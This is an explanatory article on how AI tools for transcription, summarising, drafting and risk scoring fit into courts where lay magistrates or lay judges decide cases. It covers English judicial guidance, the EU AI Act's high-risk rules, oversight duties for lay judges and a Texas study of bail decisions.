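# AI tools in courts where lay magistrates sit with professional judges

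## How lay magistrates and professional judges decide cases together

In many countries, people with no legal training decide criminal cases, and sometimes civil ones too. *Judgment by Peers*, a research review by Hans, Diamond and colleagues (2024), cites a global survey in which close to two-thirds of countries relied on lay people to some extent in criminal cases. Jurors are the best-known example, but they reach their verdict apart from the judge. In England and Wales, lay magistrates form the whole bench, with a lawyer to advise them. In Germany, Sweden, Japan and Taiwan, lay people sit beside professional judges and vote with them. Courts have begun to give some of the people involved AI tools for transcribing hearings, summarising files, drafting reasons or estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The effect of such a tool depends a good deal on who receives it and how much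 say the others have in the decision.

A lay magistrate is a person without a legal qualification who volunteers to decide cases in court, as in England and Wales. A lay judge is a citizen who decides cases together with professional judges, in a court called a mixed panel. "Lay member" covers both. Legal systems value lay members mainly for the community's knowledge they bring and the legitimacy they lend to a verdict. Most research on judging with AI tools has involved professional judges, or lay volunteers in experiments, and very little of it has involved observing lay magistrates at work.

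### The magistrates' bench in England and Wales

Criminal defendants in England and Wales first appear in a magistrates' court, and most cases end there. Hans and colleagues report that these courts handle about 98% of criminal cases, though that figure dates from 2005. Two or three lay magistrates sit together to decide whether the defendant is guilty and, after a conviction, the sentence. Three magistrates decide by majority, but if only two sit and they disagree, another bench must rehear the case. In some courtrooms, a professional district judge does the same work alone.

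Trials before lay magistrates are adversarial, so the prosecution and defence present the evidence. The magistrates rarely ask questions and have no investigator's dossier to study beforehand. They have one lawyer to help them, the legal adviser, who manages the cases, answers questions of law and may join them while they deliberate, but has no vote. The adviser is therefore better placed than the magistrates to notice that an AI summary has got the law wrong. In 2026 the House of Commons Justice Committee found a "chronic shortage" of suitably qualified advisers. The government recruited 108 in 2025/26 but conceded that keeping them remains a risk.

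Magistrates numbered about 15,000 in 2025, and the government wants 21,000 by 2028-29. Rutherford, a critic of the government's court reforms, writes in the opinion piece *Jury trials are still under threat* (2026) that magistrates receive ten days of preparatory training and must sit at least 13 days a year, and that over 90% come from white-collar careers. In 2024 the longest prison sentence they could impose rose from six months to 12. The Magistrates' Association's *Response to the Justice Committee Report on the Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) describes this transition as successful, and ministers want to raise the limit to 18 months, with the option of 24. Hans and colleagues cite work from 1990 which found that lay magistrates tended to punish more leniently than their professional colleagues, mostly because they gave more attention to the individual offender. Both groups have changed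 since then.

A magistrate can also decide a minor case alone. Under the single justice procedure, which Parliament created in 2015, the magistrate reads the papers, with access to a legal adviser, and decides guilt and penalty without a hearing unless the defendant asks for one. The prosecutor begins the case with a "single justice procedure notice" (*Explanatory Notes Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, 2015). The government argued in the fact sheet *Removing high volume, low level 'regulatory cases' from traditional magistrates' courtrooms* that speeding, uninsured driving and television licence cases took up courtroom time although the defendants very often stayed away. The procedure does save courtroom time, but the magistrate has no colleague to disagree with and often hears nothing from the defendant, so nobody is likely to supply a fact missing from the papers.

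### Judge and magistrates together in the Crown Court

The Crown Court tries the more serious criminal cases, normally with a jury, and also hears appeals from the magistrates' courts. These appeals are the main cases in English criminal justice that a professional judge and lay magistrates decide together. A defendant can appeal against conviction or sentence without needing permission, and a judge and two magistrates hear the appeal, as the MP Jess Brown-Fuller explained in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Ninth sitting) Debate*, 2026). The defendant does not have to give grounds. The court hears the whole case again, including the evidence, and decides by majority. The two magistrates can therefore outvote the judge on the facts or the sentence, but they must follow the judge's ruling on the law.

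Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told the same committee that defendants appeal in only about 1% of magistrates' cases (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 7*, 2026). She took this as a sign of confidence in the magistrates. That may partly explain the low rate, but a defendant can also let a bad decision stand because a second hearing takes time and money.

The Courts and Tribunals Bill, which the government introduced in February 2026, would end the automatic rehearing. An appellant would have to set out written grounds, and a Crown Court judge would give permission only if the appeal was reasonably arguable. The court would then overturn a conviction only if it was unsafe, and a sentence only if it was manifestly excessive or wrong in law or principle. Magistrates' courts would have to record trials and sentencing hearings to provide evidence for this narrower review. By late October the government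 was piloting audio recording in seven courtrooms, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Thousands step forward in record magistrate recruitment drive* (2026). Kieran Mullan, the shadow justice minister, objected that the judge would often decide on written papers and transcripts alone. Transcript errors would matter far more if a judge relied on the transcript to decide whether to allow an appeal than they do when witnesses will give evidence again.

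A second joint bench, for trials, has only been recommended. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, proposed replacing the jury with a judge and two magistrates in cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. JUSTICE, a law reform charity that opposes restrictions on jury trial, points out that the Bill went further than he did. As introduced, it gave these cases to a judge alone, in a new "bench division" of the Crown Court. *The Nutshell Guide to the Courts and Tribunals Bill 2026* (Criminal Bar Association, 2026) explains that the division would cover "either-way" offences, which either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court can try. In committee, a minister defended the change by arguing that a judge sitting alone saves time (Hansard, 2026). The Justice Committee replied that the government should have produced firmer evidence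 of the saving alongside the Bill.

On 4 October 2026 the government gave way and announced in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) that it would scrap most judge-alone trials, keeping them only for technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases. The Commons passed the amended Bill, which entered the House of Lords on 14 October, and in November JUSTICE was briefing peers for the report stage. Leveson's proposal for a judge to sit with two magistrates is therefore neither law nor part of the Bill, because ministers first left the magistrates out of the bench division and then dropped the division itself. Lay magistrates still stand to gain work, because the Bill takes away the defendant's right to choose a jury in either-way cases and lengthens the sentences magistrates can pass. Rutherford cites a government estimate that these two changes would move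 5,500 jury trials to the magistrates' courts.

### Mixed panels in Germany, Sweden, Japan and Taiwan

Mixed panels are the normal form of lay participation in continental Europe. Machura, Kutnjak Ivković and Hans (2023), in *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union*, found mixed criminal courts in 18 member states. The professional and lay judges typically decide everything together, from the admissibility of evidence to the sentence, and their votes carry equal weight. A professional always presides. Shen, in *Taiwan's Citizen Judges Act* (2022), groups Taiwan's newer system with these courts and with Japan's system, which Taiwan drew on. In all four countries below, the lay judges vote on both guilt and sentence.

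| Country | Usual panel at first instance | Votes needed to convict | What the judges know before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | One professional and two lay judges in the local court; up to three professionals and two lay judges in the regional court | Two-thirds | The professionals prepare from the investigation file; the lay judges ordinarily do not |
| Sweden | One professional and three lay judges | A majority; a tie favours the defendant | The judgment must rest on what the parties present at the hearing |
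| Japan | Three professionals and six lay judges, for serious crimes | A majority that includes at least one professional | The prosecutor files the indictment without the investigation file |
| Taiwan | Three professionals and six lay judges, for serious crimes | Six of nine, including at least one professional and one lay judge | The prosecutor files the indictment without the investigation file |

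Lay and professional judges have equal votes, but the voting rules can give them unequal power. In a German local court, two lay judges can convict or acquit against the professional's vote. In a regional court with five judges, a conviction needs four votes, so the two lay judges can block a conviction but cannot convict on their own. In Sweden, three lay judges who agree can outvote the presiding judge either way. In Japan, the six lay judges cannot convict unless at least one professional agrees, but five of them can prevent a conviction. Taiwan's lay judges also cannot convict on their own, and because the threshold for conviction is higher there, four of them can prevent one.

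In practice, access to the file matters as much as the vote. A German presiding judge who has read the file knows what each witness told the police and can tell when the story changes. The lay judges are hearing the evidence for the first time. An AI summary of the file could narrow that gap if the whole panel received it. It could also do harm, because lay judges who have read only the summary cannot tell what it left out, and because they are supposed to judge on what they hear in court.

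The length of service differs too. Japanese and Taiwanese lay judges serve for a single trial, so any tool used in it will be new to them. German lay judges serve for a fixed term and might learn how a tool tends to behave.

### How often lay judges change the outcome

In their classic 1972 study of influence in German mixed courts, Casper and Zeisel found that lay judges rarely influenced the verdict on guilt but had some influence on sentencing, according to a summary by Hans and colleagues. This difference is plausible because a verdict depends on legal definitions and rules of proof, which professional judges know better, while a choice such as that between a fine and a suspended sentence leaves more room for a lay person's sense of fairness.

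Later research has mostly reached similar conclusions. Hans and colleagues review studies from Sweden, Croatia and Germany, which found that professional judges dominate deliberation and that lay judges seldom disagree with them. In the Argentine province of Córdoba, panels have eight lay people and only three professionals, and a majority decides, yet more than three-quarters of verdicts were unanimous. When panels split, the lay members tended to be more lenient. Norway replaced its last juries with mixed courts on which lay judges can outvote the professionals, but nobody has shown how often they do.

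A unanimous vote does not show why the judges agreed. Eight lay people may agree with three professionals because the evidence was clear, because the professionals explained the law well, or because they pressured those who disagreed. Hans and colleagues note that lay judges generally feel respected and able to take part, but that professionals at times press them to change their position. Selection may also explain some of the agreement, since German courts often reappoint lay judges with a "judge-like" background and attitude, who might have reached the professional's answer without any help. A study that counts only the cases in which lay judges changed the result will miss those in which a presiding judge moderated a proposal because he expected them to object.

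Another method is to compare results with and without lay judges. Rieko Kage, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo who writes in the same collection as Shen, reports that in Japan in 2020, 1.32% of trials with lay judges ended in acquittal, compared with 0.13% of trials without them. Many experts had expected lay judges to be more punitive. However, lay judges in Japan hear only serious crimes, and a murder trial differs from a routine theft case in many ways besides who decides it. Kage also reports that death sentences fell from 18 in 2002, before the reform, to two in 2019. Other things changed over that period too, so neither comparison isolates the effect of lay judges.

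The conduct of the presiding judge probably explains part of the variation between courts. Machura and colleagues report that lay judges contribute most when the professional treats them as equals, encourages open discussion and explains the law as the panel goes along. Lay judges with special expertise also carry more weight than ordinary ones. Jerry Cheng, a critic of Taiwan's system who founded the Taiwan Jury Association, compared the mixed panel to putting wolves and rabbits together and predicted that the wolves would eat the rabbits. He was speaking before the system began work in 2023, but the European studies give his prediction some support.

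If lay judges already tend to defer to the most expert person in the room, they may also defer to an AI tool, or the tool may give more influence to the professional judge who knows how to use it. Whether either happens is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the kind of tool.

### Three kinds of tool, and what it means to check them

Text tools can transcribe hearings, summarize long files and draft the court's reasons. Many now use generative AI, which produces text in response to instructions. A text tool may not recommend an outcome, but a summary that omits one fact about a defendant can still change their sentence. Someone can at least check for such errors by comparing the summary with the file.

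A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court, based on recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions. A bench has nothing to compare the score with, because an estimate of 30% cannot turn out right or wrong for a single defendant. Only the tool's results across many defendants show whether its estimates are reliable. The score becomes a recommendation, an output that points to a particular decision, when someone attaches a rule to it, such as release below a certain score and cash bail above it.

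Searchable databases of past sentences retrieve earlier cases and need not use AI. A judge enters the features of an offence and sees the range of sentences that courts have passed for similar ones. The database does not make forecasts about the defendant. It can give a lay judge on a first case some of the background that a professional knows from experience. But the range describes past practice, which may have been wrong, and it changes with the features the judge enters.

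The usual safeguard for any AI tool in court is human oversight, which means that a person has both the duty and the practical ability to check, reject or correct the tool's output before it takes effect. For example, a bench of magistrates might receive an AI summary of a probation report that omits the defendant's care of a disabled parent. The court exercises oversight if the legal adviser, who has the full report open, notices the omission and tells the bench before it passes sentence. If the court had only the summary, it would still have a duty to check it but no practical way to do so.

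An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. For example, a tool might recommend release on bail, but the magistrates keep the defendant in custody because they have just heard that he went to the complainant's house the night before. They may be right, or they may be overreacting. The term covers both possibilities, so the number of overrides doesn't measure good judgment unless someone also reviews the cases.

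Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a mixed panel deliberating over an assault might have an automatic transcript in which the defendant says "I did hit him", while one lay judge remembers hearing "I didn't hit him". The panel would show automation bias if it settled the matter by rereading the transcript instead of playing the available recording.

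## What the rules let an AI tool do in court

Before an AI tool is used, a court has to settle which tasks it may do and who may use it. Transcribing a hearing is the task furthest from the verdict or sentence. Summarising comes closer, because a summary leaves things out, and legal research comes closer again, because it supplies the rule the court will apply. A tool that drafts reasons puts an argument into words, sometimes before the judges have finished deliberating. A risk score adds a claim about the defendant that no witness has made. A recommendation turns that claim into a proposed decision. At the opposite extreme from transcription, the tool decides the case itself.

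This order is only a rough guide to harm. A wrong word in the transcript of a confession can do more damage than a clumsy draft that the judge rewrites. But the rules in England and Wales and in the European Union (EU) get stricter the closer a tool's work is to the decision, and both reserve the decision for people.

### Advice for judges and a policy for their tools

Senior judges in England and Wales have issued two main documents on AI. One of them, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), advises individual users. The judiciary first issued it in December 2023 and revised it in April and October 2025. The October text, available in full in EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, lists summarising long texts and routine administration as potentially useful tasks, and legal research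 and legal analysis as "tasks not recommended".

Users must check the accuracy of anything a tool gives them before relying on it, and judges must always read the underlying documents themselves, though a summary can help them find a page. This limits how much time AI could save in the single justice procedure, where a magistrate decides cases alone on the papers. A summary might quickly show her what a case is about, but she would still have to read the papers.

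The advice on legal research is that a judge may use AI to remind herself of law she would recognise as correct, but that it is a poor way to find new law she cannot verify. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that he defended this by saying he already knew the answer and could tell whether the text was acceptable. A lay magistrate can rarely do that on a point of law. She would have to check the tool's answer with the legal adviser, whom she could have asked in the first place.

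Birss issued the second document, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 9 October 2026, a month before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. It sets policy for the senior judges and officials who introduce tools. AI may support judicial decisions but not replace them, and Legal Cheek quotes the central prohibition: a tool must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. (Automatic online conviction, which Parliament authorised in 2022 for certain minor offences, is a separate statutory procedure with a standard penalty and needs no AI.)

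*Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the responsible office holder must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK, offer enterprise data protection and have no web access.

These conditions are stricter than the earlier advice. The 2025 guidance explains how to use public chatbots with care, chiefly by never typing in anything private. Under the new policy, a magistrate who asks a public chatbot even a harmless question about a case would probably be breaking the rules. Cutting off the web protects confidential papers, but it also stops an approved tool from looking up the latest Court of Appeal judgments. The tool will remain poor for research unless someone connects it to a reliable legal database.

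Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that a steering group under the lead judge for AI must assess the legal, ethical and security issues before any new product or use can go ahead. The Ministry of Justice develops several of the tools and wants them to reduce delays, so judges need a way to refuse a tool that saves time but interferes with their work.

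The duty to approve every output is easier to apply to a judge who sits alone than to three magistrates whose legal adviser has used a tool to prepare a note of the evidence or a draft of their reasons. The magistrates are still responsible for the decision. The 2025 guidance asks office holders to discuss AI use with the advisers and clerks who work for them. A lay bench could do this by asking before the hearing whether anyone has used AI on the material the magistrates are about to read, and what that person checked.

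### Who has access

The guidance covers lay magistrates, although it does not mention them. It applies to every judicial office holder for whom the Lady Chief Justice is responsible, and she counts magistrates as part of the judiciary in her foreword to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026). The guidance also applies to magistrates' legal advisers.

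A magistrate can be bound by the rules without having an AI tool to use. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* reports that the April 2025 update highlighted Copilot Chat, a private AI tool from Microsoft. Magistrates may be able to use it, but the guidance tells users to work on official devices, which part-time volunteers may not have.

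The pilots have clearer limits. In February 2026 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, announced plans for more AI in the courts. Coast FM's *Magistrates and judges to use more AI, says Lammy* mentions magistrates in its headline, but he named "legal advisers and district judges in the magistrates' courts" as the people who would use AI to transcribe material and summarise judgments. Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* also mentions legal advisers and judges. On this evidence, the pilots give lay magistrates no AI tool of their own, and magistrates will see AI output mainly through their legal advisers.

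Immigration judges have gone further and are testing Justice Transcribe, which turns speech at a hearing into structured notes. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work*, a web page from the government team behind the pilot, reports less note-taking and faster preparation of decisions but gives no error rates. The judges can also use a restricted version of Copilot to summarise evidence, build timelines and list the issues in dispute, which then go into a template for the decision, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*.

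Judges must not use Copilot for analysis, and the courts service insists that AI takes no part in weighing evidence. But analysis is hard to separate from other work on a case. Choosing the issues in dispute is part of analysis, and a claim can fail because nobody addressed one of its grounds. Judges may also ask the tool whether a decision has missed a point that a party raised. This seems safer if the judge has already reasoned through the case, because the tool can then add a point for her to consider without having set her starting point.

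In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced trials of AI assistants in the Crown Court. *UK government trials AI tools in courts to cut backlog* (Bicer, 2026) describes assistants that would help lawyers and court staff with legal research and case analysis. Scottish Legal News' report on the same trials, *England: Judges to test AI assistants*, includes judges among the users. If judges get these assistants, the court will need a rule for appeals in which a judge sits with two magistrates, because the judge might be the only one of the three with an AI analysis of the case.

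Other tools have less to do with the merits of a case. J-AI, a scheduling assistant, is meant to help judges list cases and spot those that need action. Judges also use AI to suggest anonymised versions of judgments they have already written, particularly in family cases, according to a speech by Birss reported in the New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026).

| Tool | Where | Users named | Source |
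|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription and summaries of judgments | Magistrates' courts | Legal advisers and district judges | Coast FM |
| Justice Transcribe | Immigration and Asylum Chamber | Judges | Justice AI Unit |
| Restricted Copilot | Immigration tribunals | Judges | Eastern Eye |
| Research and case-analysis assistants | Crown Court, in controlled trials | Lawyers and court staff; judges in one report | Bicer; Scottish Legal News |
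| J-AI, for scheduling | Courts in a planned listing trial | Judges | Computer Weekly |
| Anonymising judgments | Mainly family cases | Judges | New Law Journal |
| Justice Transcribe | Probation service | All probation officers | Bicer |

The tool in the last row is used by probation officers rather than courts, but it matters to lay magistrates. It automatically records and transcribes officers' conversations with offenders. If an officer writes a pre-sentence report from a faulty transcript, the error can reach a bench that has never used AI. The magistrates can check the report against the conversation only if someone has kept the recording and lets them hear it.

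### Leveson's review and the question of prediction

Sir Brian Leveson published the second part of his review of the criminal courts in February 2026. Szaniszlo reports in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* that Leveson urged the courts to adopt AI to reduce the backlog, provided it does not replace human judgement. Leveson writes that within a decade the courts' environment "may be unrecognisable". *Reviewing the Leveson Review Part II*, an academic critique, describes his view of AI as problematic and "borderline utopian".

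The government addressed scheduling first. Its interim response to UK Parliament, also in February, covered an AI-assisted listing tool but acknowledged that the judiciary is responsible for listing. In July the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary reported that criminal justice agencies had agreed that AI needs strong guardrails, transparency and confidentiality, and that it must assist human decisions. Ministers responded again on 12 October, and the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) gives most prominence to a trial of virtual remand hearings. These would change how magistrates see a defendant in custody, but they don't require AI.

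A tool that predicts reoffending is hard to reconcile with Leveson's condition. When magistrates decide on bail, much of their judgement is about what the defendant will do. If a tool makes that prediction, they are left to decide how much risk to accept. They could still disagree with the score, but they would be starting from the tool's prediction rather than forming their own.

The examples in the 2025 English guidance concern generative AI, and none deals with risk scores. The judiciary's July response to Leveson doesn't discuss them either. Under the position statement, a court could not let a score decide the outcome, but a bench could follow every score it received and still say it had only taken them into account.

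Courts can also receive scores from tools they haven't adopted. Probation officers in England and Wales use statistical estimates of reoffending in their assessments, which can inform pre-sentence reports. The position statement covers tools used by or on behalf of the judiciary, which doesn't clearly include a probation officer's tool. The bench should at least be able to find out which tool produced an estimate and what information it used.

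### Court tools under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many tools by their intended purpose and places the strictest duties short of a ban on those with purposes it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, point 8(a), the high-risk class includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The duties still apply when someone else, such as a clerk, uses the system on the court's behalf.

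Recital 61, which explains the provision, excludes purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments and communication between staff. It also states that final decision-making must remain a human activity. A recital helps courts interpret the law but doesn't create a prohibition by itself.

A tool that researches the law for a judge is therefore high-risk in most cases, but one that only anonymises a finished judgment is not. Transcription isn't among the examples in the recital, but a tool that merely records speech probably counts as ancillary. Tools that write summaries are harder to classify, because helping a judge understand the evidence looks like interpreting facts, but Article 6 exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A supplier could argue that a summary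 is only preparation for reading the file, though that argument is weaker when a German lay judge gets the summary and never sees the file.

The exemption doesn't apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate them. Calculating a score from a defendant's age and record would normally count as profiling, so a scoring tool that falls within Annex III could not use the exemption. Article 5 bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A system whose score is used alongside established facts about an offence may fall outside the ban but still be high-risk.

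General chatbots are harder to fit into these rules because their makers didn't design them for courts. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general tool so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A justice ministry that sets up a chatbot to interpret case files could have those duties. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice* reports that the Italian judiciary's governing council has already granted Microsoft Copilot access to court documents after a ministry trial, while requiring corrections to the problems it identified.

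The duties for high-risk AI systems don't yet apply. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, notes that justice systems will then need a fundamental rights impact assessment for their high-risk tools. A court that buys a tool now should still check its risk class, because the contract may well still be running when the duties take effect.

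The Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) gives non-binding advice that also reaches countries outside the EU. Its 2024 guidance on generative AI advises judicial professionals to use authorised tools, keep confidential data out of unsuitable ones and check every answer, including whether the cited sources exist. Most of this matches the English guidance, although CEPEJ expects more openness about AI-generated content. The Consultative Council of European Judges is also preparing an opinion on AI in judicial decisions, and its *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) gathers national replies for it.

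### What oversight would ask of a part-time lay judge

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the result. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support.

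Suppose a German local court uses a tool that summarises the investigation file and flags contradictions between witness statements. To oversee it competently, the two lay judges would need to know that it may miss a contradiction, or report one where two witnesses used different words for the same thing. They would also need to recognise when a flagged contradiction matters to the charge, which is partly a legal question. They would not need to know how to build the tool.

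The Act doesn't set a number of training hours. A general talk about AI would do little for these lay judges. It would be more useful to give them a short file and a summary with errors in it, then show them which errors they missed. The court could repeat the exercise if the tool changes during their term.

Authority is the hardest of the three requirements to satisfy. A lay judge may give the summary no weight when she votes. But if she suspects an omission, she can't simply open the witness statement, and she may hesitate to question a presiding judge who has already accepted the summary. Her vote gives her authority over the verdict, but to correct the tool she would also need a right to ask for the source passage and have the panel discuss it, subject to the rule that the court decides on the evidence at the hearing.

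The court could assign formal oversight to the presiding judge alone. Article 26 appears to allow this, because it doesn't require every member of a panel to oversee the system. This would be simpler, and a professional judge is better at catching many legal and factual errors. But it would make the lay judges depend on the person whose influence they are supposed to balance. If the lay judges see the output, they should have some training and access to its sources. If only the presiding judge sees it, he or she should tell them the tool was used, since it may affect the judge's account of the case.

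### What the parties must be told

Parties can challenge an AI error only if they know that a tool was involved, and in England and Wales they often won't. The 2025 guidance states that judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Lawyers who use AI responsibly don't normally have to mention it either. But when a litigant without a lawyer seems to have used a chatbot, the court may ask about it and about what checks the litigant made, while the litigant has no matching right to ask the court.

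The usual argument for not requiring judges to disclose their use of AI is that they have never had to list every textbook or note they used. This argument works for an email assistant, or for a reminder of a case that the judge then reads. It works less well for a summary of the defendant's own evidence, because the defendant may be the only person in the room who can spot what is missing. The magistrates' courts partly address this problem by requiring legal advisers who advise the bench in private to tell the parties what the advice was, so that they can respond. The same applies to legal advice that began with an AI tool, although the adviser may not have to reveal where it came from.

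Article 26 of the AI Act will require the deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 will add a right to an explanation of the system's role when a decision based on its output has legal effects or similarly serious consequences. Neither duty covers a tool outside the high-risk class, so the Act will require a defendant to be told about a tool that writes summaries only if the tool is classed as high-risk. CEPEJ's guidance advises judicial professionals to indicate when AI has generated an analysis or other content.

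On 18 February 2026 the Philippine Supreme Court approved rules for the country's whole judiciary, the *Governance Framework on the Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence in the Judiciary*, according to Advocates Philippines' *SC Approves Human-Centered AI Rules; Affirms Human Judgment In Courts*. The word "augmented" reflects the aim of keeping human judgment at the centre of decisions. The framework's ethical and operational guidelines emphasise fairness, accountability and transparency. Its stated purpose is to strengthen public faith in the courts' independence and impartiality.

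Philippine courts, like any others, have to choose between two kinds of transparency about AI tools. A court can publish a list of its tools and the rules for using them, which lets journalists and researchers question the system but doesn't tell a defendant whether a tool summarised his file. For that, the court has to give notice in the individual case. Publishing a list is cheaper, but only individual notice allows a mistake to be corrected before the decision.

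The parties need to know what the AI tool did, who received its output and which documents it drew on, so a notice that "AI may have assisted the court" would be almost useless. If the panel read a summary produced by the tool, the parties should normally get a copy. If the summary left out that a defendant cares for a disabled parent, for example, the defendant's lawyer could then point this out before sentencing. The lay magistrates need the same information, because they can't discuss a correction to a document they don't know exists.

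The table shows how the two main sets of rules treat each task. The duties for high-risk systems in the right-hand column apply from 2 December 2027. Where the classification depends on how a court uses the tool, the entry gives the most likely interpretation.

| Task | England and Wales | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | Judges and legal advisers are testing it; the user must check the text | Probably ancillary if the tool only records speech |
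| Summarising | Useful as an aid, but judges must still read the documents | Probably high-risk if it helps the court interpret facts; the exemption for preparatory tasks may apply |
| Legal research | Not recommended for law the user cannot verify | High-risk in most cases |
| Drafting reasons | The tool must not displace judicial reasoning; the office holder must approve the text | High-risk if the tool applies law to facts; correcting the language of a finished text probably is not |
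| Scoring risk | The guidance has no specific advice; a score must not displace discretion | High-risk if a court uses it to assess a case; banned if it predicts crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Recommending an outcome | The tool must not displace the court's own reasoning or discretion | High-risk |
| Deciding | Prohibited for AI under the position statement | The final decision must remain human, according to recital 61 |

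## What lay members, professional judges and AI tools should each contribute

A natural way to share the work of deciding a case is to give each participant the part they seem best at. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A tool applies recorded facts in the same way every time.
2. Professional judges know the law and the procedure.
3. Lay members know the social context, meaning facts about a person's circumstances and community that bear on a fair decision and are often missing from recorded data. They also know what the community would consider reasonable.
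4. A court will therefore decide better if each makes their own contribution and leaves the rest to the others.

Each premise is partly true. The conclusion also assumes that the three contributions come apart cleanly, and in a bail decision they often don't.

Suppose a woman accused of stealing from her employer looks after her father, who has dementia. She missed her first court date because his day centre closed without warning, and the second because a sitter cancelled. She emailed the court that morning, but nobody added the email to her file. The police have arrested her on a warrant, and three lay magistrates must decide whether to release her until the trial. Their record lists both missed dates but doesn't include her reasons for missing them.

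### Would a formula be more consistent than a judge?

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The county hires these magistrates, so the findings don't concern lay volunteers. After a short hearing, each magistrate chose between a personal bond, which releases the defendant without payment, and a secured bond, which requires cash bail.

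The researchers built small decision trees for each magistrate, which predict a decision from a few yes-or-no questions about recorded facts such as age and earlier warrants. The researchers then set aside the cases that none of a magistrate's best trees could predict, about 18% of all cases, and fitted a new tree to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

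That figure overstates how well the formulas match the magistrates' decisions. Removing the cases that similar models got wrong makes any model look better, and before that removal the best tree for each magistrate matched anywhere from about 60% to 99% of decisions. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a formula that always refused would have scored well too. The researchers partly addressed this by also reporting a score that gives equal weight to granted and refused bonds, and two of the trees they describe still reached about 93%. Many of these magistrates do seem to follow a simple pattern most of the time.

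Magistrates don't all decide bond cases by the same standard. When the researchers matched cases on recorded facts, a magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues call the 55% figure close to random guessing. That comparison is too simple, because two magistrates who each refused a bond to 82.5% of defendants at random would agree about 71% of the time. The low figure probably reflects large differences in how often individual magistrates grant a bond, or the way the researchers drew the pairs. Some of the matched cases will also have differed in ways nobody recorded.

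One of the disagreements resembles the carer's case. In 438 cases, the defendant was poor, had at most one earlier warrant and had first been arrested for missing court. The models of two of the magistrates produced opposite results in 337 of these cases (77%).

The first premise holds only in a limited form. A fixed formula would treat two identical records identically, which 21 magistrates don't do. But somebody has to choose the formula, and past decisions are a doubtful guide. Race ranked among the more important variables for 12 of the 21 magistrates, and a tool that imitated them could repeat that pattern consistently. The models are also of the magistrates' decisions, not of whether defendants came back to court. The premise can't be assumed to hold for generative AI without further testing, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

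### Where legal knowledge runs out

Professional judges know more law than lay members. In a magistrates' court the legal adviser can supply much of that knowledge, so even a bench without a professional judge can meet the second premise. The premise matters less where the law leaves the bench a choice.

Manchanda and colleagues explain this by the difference between rules and standards. In Harris County, a rule requires prompt release for most ordinary misdemeanours, without any discretion. For the more serious misdemeanours there is only a standard, under which the magistrate must find "clear and convincing evidence" of a flight risk or a danger to public safety before imposing a secured bond. The magistrates in the study worked under that standard and still differed widely.

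A legal adviser can explain to the bench hearing the carer's case that it must decide whether there are strong enough grounds to believe she will miss court again. How much her two missed dates prove is for the bench to judge, not the adviser. An AI tool could count those dates, but it has no more authority than the adviser to decide what they prove.

### Facts missing from the record

The strongest support for the third premise comes from the cases that the Texas models failed to predict. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and found an explanation for each. Some forms contained errors, such as two incompatible kinds of bond both being ticked. In other cases, the magistrate knew about charges outside the county that were missing from the data. In the rest, the decision depended on details that came out at the hearing.

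One defendant told the magistrate that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and he got a personal bond. In two other cases the data showed the same offence, assault on a family member. One man had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. Only the first got a personal bond. The researchers treat all such cases as noise, which makes sense for building a model, but these are the cases in which a human decision-maker is most useful to a court.

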